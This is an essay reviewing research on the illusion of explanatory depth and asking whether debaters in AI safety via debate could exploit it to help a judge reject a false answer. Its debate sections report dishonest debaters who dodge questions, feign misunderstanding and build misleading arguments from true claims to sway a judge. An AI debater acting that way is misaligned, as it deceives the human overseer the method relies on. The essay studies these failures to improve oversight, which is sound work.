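# The Illusion of Explanatory Depth and Whether Asking for Mechanisms Could Help a Judge in an AI Debate

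## What the illusion is and why it matters for AI debate

The illusion of explanatory depth is people's tendency to overrate how well they could explain how something works. Suppose a woman in a psychology experiment rates her understanding of zippers as 5 on a scale from 1 (very little understanding) to 7 (very thorough understanding). The experimenter then asks her to write down how a zipper joins two strips of cloth. She writes that the slider pushes the teeth together, but she can't say why the teeth stay locked once the slider has passed, or why the same slider pulls them apart on the way back. When asked to rate her understanding again, she picks 3, even though nobody has told her she was wrong or taught her anything about zippers in the meantime.

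The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the effect in 2002. Later researchers have found it for historical events and government policies as well as for devices and natural phenomena. It matters for AI safety because debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems, leaves the final decision to a judge, who may feel that she understands an answer that is wrong.

The number the woman gives herself is her rated understanding. The experimenter asks her to write a mechanistic explanation, an account of how each step causes the next, from start to finish. Experimenters spell this out because "how does it work?" is ambiguous in English. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who is trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker and asks how it works. They want to know how to operate the speaker, so an answer about short-range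 radio waves wouldn't help them. Similarly, a person who rates her understanding of zippers while thinking of how to use them may well deserve a 7.

### How psychologists measure it

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) describes the three phases of the standard task. Participants first rate how well they understand each item on a list, such as a zipper, a can opener and a speedometer. They then explain one of the items as fully as they can, and finally rate that item again on the same scale. In the paper's wording, the explanation should state "how each step causes the next step in one continuous chain". For a quartz watch, the chain has to run from one movement of the second hand to the next. The measure of the illusion is the average drop between the two ratings across all participants.

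Rozenblit and Keil's original procedure was longer. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024), participants learned to use the scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, rated 48 items, and wrote explanations of four. They also answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's account of it. Unlike a bare request to explain, an expert's account shows people what they missed, so it matters which of these steps came before a given rating. In two of those early studies, the illusion was about half a standard deviation (a Cohen's d of 0.49), a medium-sized effect by the usual conventions in psychology.

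Ratings can drop for reasons other than explaining. Meyers and colleagues point out that people's self-ratings often start high and fall when they are asked again, whatever happens in between. Participants asked the same question twice may also infer that their first answer seemed exaggerated. Studies therefore need a comparison group whose members rate themselves twice without explaining anything.

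Researchers also distinguish between a specific effect, where people lower their rating of how well they understand the thing they tried to explain, and a general effect, where they lower their ratings for things they weren't asked to explain. For example, Meyers and colleagues found that people who had tried to explain a zipper then reported knowing less about how snow forms.

### Two neighbouring effects

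People are overconfident about much more than their ability to explain things. Gaviria and Corredor list findings of overconfidence in recall of memorised material, science quizzes, text comprehension and financial decisions. But people overrate their knowledge of how zippers work more than their knowledge of the world's capitals, so the illusion is not just another instance of general overconfidence. Something about explanatory knowledge in particular makes it hard for people to judge how much of it they have.

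The Dunning-Kruger effect concerns differences between people. Waytz (2017), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, summarises Justin Kruger and David Dunning's finding that the lowest scorers on tests of logical reasoning, grammar and humour were the most likely to overestimate their scores. Researchers measure the illusion of explanatory depth without a test score, by comparing a person's rating of their own understanding with the same person's rating a few minutes later. Educated people also show the illusion, and Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field of training, but not everyday topics.

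*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) lists the illusion of explanatory depth as one of nine overlapping illusions. Another affects listeners, who tend to think that someone giving an explanation understands the matter well and that the explanation is correct and complete. A judge listening to two fluent debaters could easily be subject to this illusion too.

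### Rated understanding and three things it resembles

Rated understanding is a person's opinion of herself, and discussions of the illusion easily run it together with other things.

A person's actual understanding is what she could explain or predict if tested. She can rate her understanding of bicycles a 5 and then mistakenly draw the chain running around both wheels. Her rating may later fall to 3 without any change in what she knows about bicycles.

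Confidence in an answer is the probability a person gives to a particular claim being true, and it often doesn't match her rated understanding. Most people have no idea how aspirin works but are nearly certain that it relieves headaches. Their certainty is justified because their evidence (they have taken it, and doctors recommend it) has nothing to do with the mechanism. If such a person were asked to explain how aspirin works, her rated understanding might fall from 5 to 2, while her confidence that it works could reasonably stay at 99 percent.

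Willingness to change one's mind is also separate from how sure one is. Someone who is 95 percent sure of something may drop it as soon as a specialist contradicts her, while someone who is 60 percent sure may not listen to anybody. Studies of political opinion usually record position extremity, the distance of an opinion from the midpoint of the response scale, rather than measuring any of these directly. On a scale from 1 to 7, a supporter of a carbon tax who answers 7 is three points from the midpoint. If she moves to 5, she has become more moderate, but she may still believe every factual claim about the tax that she did before.

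Much of the dispute about the illusion's usefulness is over whether people who lower their ratings of their own understanding also become less confident in their answers or more willing to change their minds. Waytz calls the illusion "a powerful tool for cooling off heated political disagreements", based on experiments in which people both rated their understanding lower and took less extreme positions. Those experiments were about policy opinions, so they don't settle what happens to someone's belief in a factual answer.

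### AI safety via debate

Developers train many AI systems on human judgements of their output, and this stops working once people can no longer tell good output from bad. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect this problem with systems that match or exceed human abilities across a wide range of tasks. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to get a sound verdict from a judge who couldn't have found the answer alone.

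In an AI debate, two systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge, who knows less than either of them, then decides which one gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other side's loss, and training pushes each system towards whatever wins.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which is ahead at first because it sounds warmer. The first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that two strong opponents each thought was their best chance, rather than a full list of considerations about both places. The exchange ends when one side has nothing left to say that would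 change her mind.

All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They support it with an analogy from complexity theory, in which a fast algorithm H takes the place of the human judge. Given a question q, H alone can settle only what it can compute directly. If a debater supplies an argument x, H can settle any question where the answer is yes exactly when there is an x that makes H(q, x) true. If an opponent then replies y, H can settle any question where the answer is yes exactly when there is an x that makes H(q, x, y) true for every y. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time.

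A judge in a debate can catch a lie about a quantity she could never compute herself. Suppose a debater gives the wrong number of primes below a billion. It must also give a count for each half of the range, and at least one of those counts must be wrong too, or they won't add up to the total. The opponent points to the half with the wrong count, the debater has to split that half in turn, and after about thirty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check the addition and test whether that number is prime.

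Irving and colleagues also tried a version with people. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge did not, and each debater could reveal one pixel. A liar who passed off the cat's green eye as a blade of grass then had to explain why there was no green above or below it. The researchers found lying extremely difficult in informal play, but they ran no formal test. The judge also had no prior reason to expect a dog.

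### When the false answer sounds right

In 2019 a team at OpenAI ran debates between people on questions where the judge did have such a reason. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes the questions as mainly "simple but counterintuitive physics questions". Barnes, Christiano and colleagues give an example in *Writeup*, their account of that work. An ice cube with a large air bubble in it is floating in water. When the ice melts, does the water level go down, stay the same or rise?

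The water level stays the same when the ice melts. A floating cube pushes aside its own weight in water, and the air in the bubble weighs next to nothing, so the meltwater fills the space that the cube took up below the surface. But "it goes down" sounds right, because the bubble took up room and its air escapes, which seems to leave less in the glass. If the judge reasons this way, the honest debater (the one arguing for the true answer) starts at a disadvantage.

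Barnes and colleagues found that their early debates did not work reliably, even with very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions or pretended not to understand them. They often broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were individually true. The honest debater seemed to do worse when it could only attack a persuasive breakdown of this kind than when it built its own case.

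Irving and colleagues anticipated this difficulty when they asked whether any argument would work on a judge who already believes a debater's false opening statement. The honest debater's reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept and the judge doesn't, such as the one about floating objects and their weight. People are also prone to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what they already believe. The complexity argument helps only if judges are above some threshold of competence, a condition that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also places on debate. We can't determine from the theory whether people are above that threshold, and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) argues that only experiments on people can answer questions of this sort. Some experimenters now assign prior beliefs to judges. In *Humans Correct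 Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), some AI judges receive a belief about the topic before the debate, which they may revise if the debate gives them strong enough reasons.

Irving and colleagues suggested several remedies, including majority votes, selection of less biased judges, and training. They also thought strong debaters would probably learn to change the judge's belief bias. That would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and do harm otherwise.

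The illusion of explanatory depth suggests a tactic for an honest debater. Before arguing for its own answer, the debater asks the judge to write down, step by step, how the melting cube makes the water level go down. The judge starts with the bubble taking up room in the water. Next she has to explain how much of the cube sits below the surface and what determines that amount, and she gets stuck or notices that a hollow cube ought to float higher than a solid one. She then rates her understanding of the problem lower than before. The proposal is that her confidence in "it goes down" will also drop, say from 85 percent to 60, and that she will then consider the true but surprising answer more seriously.

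The wording of the request matters. "Why do you think the level goes down?" is a request for reasons, and the judge can answer it without describing a mechanism, by saying that it's obvious or that a teacher once told her so. It is also unusual for a debater to question the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judges could question the debaters and ask them to address particular points. Here the judge has to work through the false answer herself before she has heard any argument against it.

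## The first experiments: devices, natural phenomena, facts and stories

Rozenblit and Keil reported twelve studies in their 2002 paper. In the first six, they showed that people overrate their understanding of devices. They then tested facts, procedures, narratives and natural phenomena in Studies 7 to 10, to see whether people overrate every kind of knowledge equally, and looked for causes of the illusion in the last two. Studies 7 to 10 matter most for using the illusion in a debate, because they bear on which false answers could be put in doubt by asking for an explanation.

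### What participants did

Participants in the original task rated their understanding of the same item five times. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, followed this procedure closely with 83 students, and their account shows what each rating was for.

The training on the scale fixed what the numbers meant. Without it, a participant could change her idea of what a 5 means halfway through, and her rating would drop even though she thought she understood the item as well as before. After the training, each participant went through the list of items and rated "how well you feel you understand each one". This was the first rating, and its wording later became the main target of criticism.

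Next she wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of an item and rated her understanding again. She then answered a question about the critical part of the mechanism, which Rozenblit and Keil called the diagnostic question, and rated her understanding a third time. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) reports that participants in the original study who had explained a lock had to say how one would pick it. Someone who thinks of a lock only as a thing that a key turns can't answer this. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz asked how pulling the handle of a manual air pump makes air enter the chamber.

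The participant then read a short explanation by an expert and gave two more ratings. For the fourth, she rated how well she had understood the item before reading the explanation, now that she had seen what a full one looked like. For the fifth, she rated her current understanding. A high fifth rating only means that she learned something from the expert, so it isn't evidence for or against the illusion.

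The size of the illusion therefore depends on which later rating we subtract from the first. After writing an explanation, a participant can judge her understanding only by her own attempt. When she rates herself again after the diagnostic question, she also knows which part of the mechanism the experimenter considers critical, and she may have skipped that part. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz decided in advance to use this third rating because they considered it the most accurate measure of what participants thought they could explain.

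A debater could copy the first two of these steps without giving the judge any information about the true answer. It could ask her how the melting ice cube lowers the water level, and then ask what determines how much of the cube sits below the surface. The second request works like a diagnostic question. It's also a bigger intervention than simply asking for an explanation, because it directs her to the weak point, so we shouldn't expect the simpler request to have the same effect.

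If ratings followed a bell curve, an effect of half a standard deviation, as in Studies 2 and 3, would leave roughly 31 percent of the later ratings above the average first rating. So the effect is easy to see in a group, but many people still rate themselves highly after explaining. Gaviria and Corredor report that an experimenter comparing two separate groups would need 64 people in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of this size, whereas a debate usually has one judge.

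### Devices compared with other kinds of knowledge

Rozenblit and Keil found the illusion for natural phenomena such as tides and rainbows as well as for devices, so it doesn't depend on having owned or handled the thing in question. The finding is relevant to debate because the physics questions that caused trouble in OpenAI's human debates are about natural phenomena.

They got a different result for other kinds of knowledge. According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's summary, the illusion was absent for procedures and much smaller for facts and narratives. The procedures were tasks like baking a cake, the facts were things like the names of capital cities, and the narratives were the plots of films. Meyers and colleagues use these exceptions to distinguish the illusion from general overconfidence.

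The procedures in effect served as a comparison group for the devices, and they also rule out some less interesting explanations for the drop in ratings. If asking twice were enough to lower a high rating, the drop should have appeared for cooking pasta, which most people presumably rate quite highly at first. Writing out a recipe is also tiring and forces a person to put vague knowledge into words, yet people who did this rated their knowledge about the same afterward.

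Procedures aren't a perfect comparison group, because people are good at explaining familiar ones. Someone who writes down how to boil pasta succeeds and has no reason to lower her rating, whereas people usually fail when they try to explain how a zipper works. The comparison therefore shows that people judge their knowledge of procedures more accurately, but it doesn't show whether this is because of something about mechanisms or because people have cooked pasta and have never had to explain a zipper. A fairer test would use procedures that people think they know but have rarely carried out.

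Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, attributed the illusion to "several distinctive properties of explanatory understanding not found in other forms of knowledge". In 2026, Shiffrin and colleagues still described the illusion as larger than people's misjudgements of how well they can recall a film or make an international phone call.

### An ambiguous question

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that the instructions caused much of the contrast. As with the Bluetooth speaker, a student asked how well she understands a zipper may think the question is about using it. After trying to explain the parts, she rates her knowledge of them instead, so her second rating can be lower even though both are accurate. This confusion is much less likely with baking a cake, because the first rating and the written answer are both about how to do it.

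To test this, they told some students to base their first rating on how deeply they understood the physical and mechanical workings of each object, while the others got the original wording. All the students then explained how a zipper and an air pump work. With the new wording, the illusion disappeared for the pump and shrank for the zipper. Across both objects, the difference between the two wordings was 0.60 standard deviations, which is at least as large as the illusion in Rozenblit and Keil's Studies 2 and 3.

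The pooled figure is less certain than it looks because the analysis, which has about 131 data points from 83 students, seems to count each student's zipper and pump results as if they came from two different people. The separate results for the zipper (0.52) and the pump (0.73) don't have this problem, and they are in the same direction. But among the students whose task was closest to the original, the new wording made a clear difference only for the pump. The difference for the zipper was 0.44, which could easily have been chance with so few students.

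The wording seems to account for a substantial part of the effect for devices, though two objects are too few to say how much. This matters for the debate proposal. A judge who lowers her rating because she has found a gap in her reasoning has some reason to doubt the answer that rests on it. But if she lowers it because she now takes the question to be about something else, she has no reason to be less confident that "the water goes down".

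### Children

Mills and Keil tested children in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade, with at least 48 children in each of two studies. The children rated their understanding of mechanical devices in one study and of procedures in the other. They then tried to explain them and rated their understanding again. Adults also rated the children's explanations.

The second and fourth graders showed a clear illusion for devices. They thought at first that they understood the devices, then lowered their ratings after explaining them. They showed no such illusion for procedures. This contrast appears by the age of seven or eight, well before children take courses in physics or engineering, and it doesn't depend on adult ideas about what an educated person ought to know.

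The kindergartners did not show the illusion clearly. It is more likely that some of them didn't notice their explanations had failed than that five-year-olds judge their understanding of machines better than nine-year-olds do. The method detects the illusion only in people who come to recognize it, so a child who gives a poor explanation and is satisfied with it gets the same score as a child who judged her understanding correctly from the start.

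### Drawing a bicycle

One way around the blind spot is to test what people know and compare it with what they claim to know. In 2006 a psychologist at the University of Liverpool published experiments that did this with bicycles. If familiarity ever helps, it should have helped here, because even among the participants who rarely or never cycled, 97 percent had learned to ride and 45 percent owned a bicycle.

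Each participant first rated her knowledge of how bicycles work from 1 to 7. Under the instructions, she didn't need to be an expert to give herself a 7, and she shouldn't compare herself with other people. She then got an incomplete sketch of a bicycle and drew in the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame. After that she chose the correct frame, pedals and chain from sets of four pictures, in case she was bad at drawing. Finally she rated her knowledge again.

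The experimenter counted only mistakes that would have seriously impaired the bicycle. Some people drew a bar of the frame from the front wheel to the back wheel, which would make steering impossible. The most common mistake in the drawings was to run the chain around both wheels, so that it would have to stretch every time the rider turned.

| Group | People | At least one drawing error | At least one error choosing pictures | Rating before | Rating after |
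|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44% | 40% | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60% | 55% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Cycling experts | 68 | 9% | 13% | 5.4 | 5.6 |

People did almost as badly with the pictures as with the drawings, so a lack of artistic skill doesn't explain much. Telling the second group, at some length, to think about what the pedals and the chain do before they started didn't help either. They made more mistakes than the first group, mostly because the group contained more women, who made about three times as many errors as men among the non-experts. (The experimenter hadn't expected this difference. The men had somewhat more experience of cycling and repairs, but that didn't seem to account for all of it.) Another 58 non-experts did the task with a real bicycle in front of them, and their error rates were much lower, at 16 percent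 for the drawings and 12 percent for the pictures, about the same as the experts'. Most people can work out where the chain goes by looking at a bicycle, but they don't know it from memory.

These results support Rozenblit and Keil's main point. People who rate their understanding above the middle of the scale often lack a basic grasp of a machine they have used since childhood. Unlike the earlier evidence, these results don't depend on participants revising their own ratings.

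The self-ratings are less encouraging. After tasks in which around half of them had made a serious mistake, the non-experts lowered their ratings by only 0.1 or 0.2 of a point, which could be due to chance. Some did write comments to the effect that they had known less than they thought. But the ratings also matched the errors poorly. The strongest correlation between the two was −0.48, so differences in errors accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in ratings. If people had learned from the tasks how much they knew, their ratings should have matched their errors better afterwards. The match improved slightly in the first group of non-experts (from −0.43 to −0.48) and got worse in the other two groups.

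In a later experiment, people worked on two bicycle tasks, alone or in pairs, and afterwards rated their own knowledge higher than before, even though they had made many errors.

Rozenblit and Keil's task lowered people's opinion of themselves, but the bicycle tasks left it more or less intact, for at least two possible reasons. First, nobody in Liverpool wrote a mechanistic explanation. A person can draw a chain with one stroke of the pen without asking what happens when the front wheel turns. Second, a wrong drawing can still look like a complete bicycle, with a chain and pedals, so the person who drew it may not notice the mistake, whereas someone stuck halfway through explaining a zipper can tell that she is stuck.

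The judge in the ice cube debate may get stuck, as the proposal assumes. But she may instead write that the bubble takes up room, that the air escapes when the ice melts, and that the level therefore drops. She would see no gap in this account, much as people may see nothing wrong with a bicycle that has a chain around both wheels. Most people in the bicycle experiments didn't notice such problems by themselves, or at least not enough to change their ratings much, so a debater takes a risk by relying on the judge to do so.

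### Film plots and familiar procedures

Ethan Meyers, who led the work on zippers and snow, returned to the contrast between kinds of knowledge in his doctoral thesis at the University of Waterloo, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* (Meyers, 2024). He preregistered all six of its experiments, meaning that he put his plans on record before collecting the data. The thesis is mainly about how explaining one thing makes people doubt their understanding of others, but three of the experiments bear on whether mechanisms are special.

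In Experiment 4 he used the plots of familiar films, and participants showed the illusion. This contradicts the earlier finding, though perhaps not sharply, because Rozenblit and Keil had found a much smaller illusion for narratives rather than none. In Experiment 5 he used common procedures and found no illusion, which matches the results for adults in 2002 and children in 2004.

Film plots may be more like devices such as zippers than like facts such as the names of capitals, because retelling a plot properly requires explaining how its events are connected, such as why the detective went back to the house and how he knew about the letter. People remember the opening, the ending and a few striking scenes, and this can feel like remembering the whole story until they have to connect the scenes. If so, the illusion concerns chains of causes in general, not just those in machines. A recipe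 also has steps in a fixed order, but a cook can follow it perfectly without knowing why any step leads to the next. This explanation fits the results of Meyers's experiments, but practice would explain them about as well, because people carry out common procedures all the time and seldom have to retell a film.

Experiment 6 is harder to interpret. Meyers added common procedures, such as making a sandwich, to the design of two of his earlier experiments, and the illusion vanished. The procedures may have lowered the first ratings. Someone who has just considered how well she understands making a sandwich may rate her understanding of a helicopter a realistic 2 instead of a generous 4, and so have no reason to lower it later. If so, the first ratings in Experiment 6 should be lower than in the earlier experiments. Alternatively, the procedures may have kept the later ratings from falling,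 by reminding people of things they understand well. In that case, the first ratings should be about the same as in the earlier experiments and the later ones higher.

Either way, a few easy items were enough to make the effect disappear, so it must be less robust than its reputation suggests. A person's rating of how well she understands helicopters seems to depend partly on the other items on the list, and not only on a fixed belief about her understanding. An AI debate on a single question wouldn't normally include easy items, but a long session with one judge and many questions might.

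### How special mechanisms are

Of the original contrasts, the one between devices and familiar procedures has the best support. Rozenblit and Keil found it in adults, Mills and Keil found it in children, and Meyers's null result for procedures fits it twenty years later. The difference between devices and stories is now in doubt. The evidence that the illusion is smaller for facts such as capital cities comes from Rozenblit and Keil's own comparison. That finding is plausible, because a person can check whether she knows the capital of Mongolia by trying to name it before she answers.

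People tend to overrate how well they can explain why one thing led to another, but they judge fairly well whether they can carry out a task they know. The claim that they overrate their grasp of mechanisms more than any other kind of knowledge is too strong. How much they overrate themselves depends on how the experimenter words the question and what else she asks about.

This suggests where an honest debater's request for an explanation might work. The ice cube question is a good candidate, since the false answer depends on a causal story about a natural phenomenon. A dispute over why a historical event happened may be another, since it resembles a film plot in the relevant way. A dispute over the date of the event is a poor candidate, because the judge either remembers the date or doesn't, and there is no chain of causes to explain. The debater would also have to avoid asking for a procedure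 by mistake. If it asks the judge how she would find out whether the water level falls, she can say that she would mark the glass, wait for the ice to melt and look at the mark. That is a good answer, but she could give it without noticing anything wrong with her theory about the bubble.

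## Why people overrate their understanding

An honest debater can aim its questions at the weak point in a judge's reasoning only if it has some idea where that point is, which depends on why she overrated her understanding. Meyers and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers did not definitively understand how the illusion works, and they listed several possible explanations. People may mistake what they can see for what they know, or confuse what an object does with how it does it. They may also think about the object too abstractly to notice what they are missing, or count knowledge they could look up as their own.

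More than one of these explanations could be true of the same person, but they lead to different predictions, and at least one can't apply to a melting ice cube.

### Parts in plain view

Most of a bicycle's mechanism is visible, so anyone who wants to know where the chain goes can look and rarely needs to remember. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people mistake this ability to look for knowledge they remember. Consistent with this, people's first ratings of their own understanding rose with a device's ratio of visible to hidden parts, a correlation that *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes as strong.

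The bicycle experiments fit this account well, because people made far fewer errors when they had a real bicycle in front of them. Similarly, people asked by the psychologists Nickerson and Adams to draw a US penny from memory left out important details, and fewer than half could pick the real design out of fifteen drawings. A familiar object is easy to recognise, and this ease can feel like understanding.

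The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Devices with mostly visible parts also tend to have fewer parts, as a bicycle does compared with a television, so people may rate themselves higher on them because they really are easier to understand. Someone who first rates her understanding of a simple device as a 6 may be right, so a high first rating isn't necessarily an overrating.

### What a device does and how it does it

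Silk-Eglit and Kurtz shrank the illusion with clearer wording, even though their students had already been trained on the rating scale. The training apparently didn't stop the students from thinking about how to use a zipper when they first rated their understanding.

In *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, Jeffrey Zemla and Daniel Corral asked 329 undergraduates to rate how well they understood how 41 devices work, on a scale from 1 to 7. Half of the students saw pictures of the whole devices. The other half saw the devices opened up or taken apart, such as a car with its hood propped open and a stapler in six pieces. The average rating was 5.37 with whole objects and 4.22 with exposed parts, and ratings were lower with exposed parts for every device except the spray bottle. Ratings fell even though no one had yet tried to explain how the devices work. Zemla and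 Corral conclude that people tend to judge their understanding of a device by whether they know what it does and how to use it, unless something reminds them of its internal parts.

This seems to conflict with Rozenblit and Keil's finding that people tend to give high ratings to their understanding of devices with visible parts. If a reminder of the mechanism lowers ratings, a bicycle should get a low one, because its mechanism is always in view. Zemla and Corral suggest that complexity could explain the finding. A television has many parts and hides them, so people may give it a low rating simply because it is hard to understand. Zemla and Corral's experiment avoids this problem by comparing two pictures of the same device, so complexity doesn't vary.

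This answers the objection to their account but doesn't refute the account based on visible parts. A picture of a stapler in six pieces shows the parts but not how they push on each other, so people can't see from it how the stapler works, as they can with a bicycle. A film of a working stapler with its cover off would be a fairer test, and it might raise ratings instead of lowering them.

The students who saw the dismantled stapler may also have had a good reason to lower their ratings, if they noticed a part they had never seen before. To rule this out, Zemla and Corral ran a second experiment without pictures. They asked 381 undergraduates, in three groups, to rate the same 41 devices. With each rating, one group also judged whether a statement about function was true or false, such as "People use alarm clocks in order to wake up on time". Another group judged statements about mechanism,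 such as "Scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound". The third group only rated the devices. None of the statements mentioned the devices, and the students never learned which answers were right.

The students who judged statements about mechanism gave an average rating of 4.84, compared with 5.10 in the function group and 5.11 in the group that saw no statements. Statements about function made no difference, which suggests that people think about function by default, though Zemla and Corral warn against relying much on the absence of a difference. The mechanism statements lowered ratings by only about a quarter of a point, but this may only be because statements about scars and serotonin are harder than statements about alarm clocks and made the students less confident.

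Zemla and Corral reply that ratings tended to fall more in the second experiment for the devices whose ratings had fallen most in the first, which a general loss of confidence wouldn't explain. But this correlation was only 0.32, across different groups of students. They suggest giving people hard mathematics problems instead, to see whether ratings fall as much.

Confusion about function can't fully explain the illusion, which also occurs for natural phenomena that have no function, such as tides and earthquakes. Rozenblit and Keil reasoned that the illusion might disappear for natural phenomena if this confusion were the cause. It was only somewhat smaller than for devices, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They called the confusion "a small factor in overconfidence for devices", but Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's results suggest that it's a larger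 one, at least for pumps and zippers. Either way, it shouldn't affect a judge rating her understanding of melting ice, and Zemla and Corral don't expect their own findings to extend to things like volcanoes.

### Thinking in outline

Something else must therefore raise people's ratings of how well they understand natural phenomena. Keil suggested that people confuse levels of a system, assuming that because they understand its larger working units, they also understand the smaller ones inside them. In Gaviria and Corredor's example, a person who can say which natural disasters are associated with climate change may assume that she also knows how greenhouse gases interact with infrared light. Rozenblit and Keil noted that explanations also have no obvious stopping point. A cook can tell when the pasta is done, but someone explaining the tides can stop at "the moon pulls the water" and feel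 that she has finished.

A judge who sees no gap in her story about the escaping air could be making this mistake, because the story leaves out the lower-level mechanism by which the cube's weight determines how much water it pushes aside.

This account is hard to test, because one can describe almost any failed explanation as an outline with the details missing. Gaviria and Corredor also object that it doesn't explain why people overrate their understanding of some mechanisms more than others, such as those from their own degree subject.

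In *Missing the trees for the forest*, Alter, Oppenheimer and Zemla (2010) proposed that the illusion comes from thinking abstractly, a broader claim that is easier to test. Someone making a list can think of it abstractly, as getting organised, or concretely, as writing things down. If she thinks of a sewing machine abstractly, she leaves out the details where she would notice a gap in her understanding. Abstract thinking should therefore raise her first rating of her understanding and make the illusion larger.

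In one experiment, people rated how well they understood how the parts of a ballpoint pen enable it to work, instead of how the pen works. The illusion was smaller with the new wording. But the new wording also makes clear that the question is about mechanism, so the result equally supports the explanation that people confuse function with mechanism.

In another experiment, people first described either why or how they do ordinary things, such as getting dressed or backing up a computer. The "why" question was meant to make them think abstractly. It affected the size of the illusion but not people's first ratings, so the difference must have arisen after they tried to explain. A theory about how people overlook gaps before they explain doesn't predict this. Zemla and Corral offer two possible explanations. Describing how one gets dressed gives a procedure, not a mechanism, and the participants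 had already read a detailed explanation of a ballpoint pen, which should have shown them what the ratings meant.

Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, tested again for a link between abstract thinking and overrating one's understanding, and found none. They measured abstract thinking with 25 choices like the one about making a list, then compared each person's score with how far their rating of their own understanding fell after they gave an explanation. The correlation was −0.07 among 202 people in one study and between −0.04 and 0.04 among 242 people in another.

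They also checked the 2010 results with p-curve analysis. If an effect is real, the statistically significant p-values should bunch well below 0.05, with more of them near 0.01 than near 0.04. The six p-values from 2010 showed no clear bunching. They were spread more evenly than one would expect even if each study had had only a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect. Six values from one article give only a rough test, and a questionnaire about making lists isn't the same as an experiment that changes how people think. Still, abstract thinking looks like the weakest of the proposed causes.

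### Knowledge that belongs to someone else

Sloman and Rabb (2016) found that people rate their own understanding of a phenomenon higher when they hear that scientists understand it than when they hear that scientists don't. They hadn't seen the scientists' explanation, so they understood the phenomenon no better. The difference disappeared when people heard that the scientists were keeping their explanation secret. People therefore seem to count other people's knowledge as their own understanding only when they could get access to it.

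Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, found that people who had searched for explanations online rated their own knowledge higher. Shiffrin and colleagues think people may make the same mistake about answers they could get from an AI, and expect such illusions to grow as the answers become easier to obtain.

Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, tested this on 102 university students with four questions, such as how zippers work. They generated detailed answers with ChatGPT in advance. One group got these answers by questioning a customised version of ChatGPT, a second read the same texts on a screen without knowing where they came from, and a third read nothing. The students then rated how good an explanation they could give, wrote one, and rated what they had written. Ratings fell most in the ChatGPT group, by 0.54 points more than in the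 group that read the texts on a screen and 0.90 points more than in the group that read nothing.

This study, presented as a conference poster, had about 34 students in each group. The most important comparison, between the two groups that had the same texts, is also the less certain of the two (p = 0.03). The published summary gives the differences between the groups but not their average ratings, so the larger fall could come from higher first ratings, as the theory predicts, or from worse explanations afterwards. The second possibility deserves some weight because the ChatGPT group wrote shorter explanations than the students who read the texts on a screen. Perhaps they read less carefully because they could always ask again, in which case part of the fall reflects that they did know less.

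If the finding holds up, it's a particular problem for debate, because the judge reads fluent answers from two AI systems that know more than she does. She may come to feel that she understands floating objects because the debaters do.

### Who is most prone to it

A debater might also want to know which judges are likely to overrate their understanding. Gaviria and Corredor asked 255 Colombian university students to rate their understanding of eight events from their country's recent history and then to explain one of them. To make the first ratings harder to think about, they had half of the students hold a pattern of four squares and two nonsense syllables in memory and gave them four seconds for each rating. The other half memorised an easier pattern and had no time limit. If people overrate themselves because they don't stop to check, the first group should have shown a larger illusion.

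The illusion was about a third of a point larger in that group, which could have been chance (p = 0.06). In both groups, students who did worse on the memory tasks showed a larger illusion (correlations of −0.23 and −0.26). Gaviria and Corredor hadn't planned this analysis and can't tell whether the load itself was responsible or whether these students had poorer working memory to begin with. They had also expected people to overrate themselves more on subjects that are embarrassing not to know about, as in their own earlier experiments, but found no such effect this time.

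Two other differences were clearer. The illusion was smaller among students who had taken courses in national history, and among those who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. For example, if soup and crackers cost $4.50 together and the soup costs $4 more than the crackers, the crackers cost 25 cents, not 50. Zemla and Corral used a similar test, and high scorers gave lower ratings in the first experiment but not the second, so the connection with test scores isn't very dependable.

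Körner and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether people who feel powerful think more abstractly and therefore overrate their understanding more, as they expected. In their first study, participants imagined either choosing a flatmate for their large apartment or urgently needing a room in an unattractive one. In the second, they imagined either hiring people for a student consultancy or applying for a job there. In the third, they filled in a questionnaire about how powerful they generally feel. Only the first study showed an effect on the illusion. Across all 607 participants, the correlation between power and the illusion was 0.07, so power accounts for about half a percent of the variation, if it matters at all.

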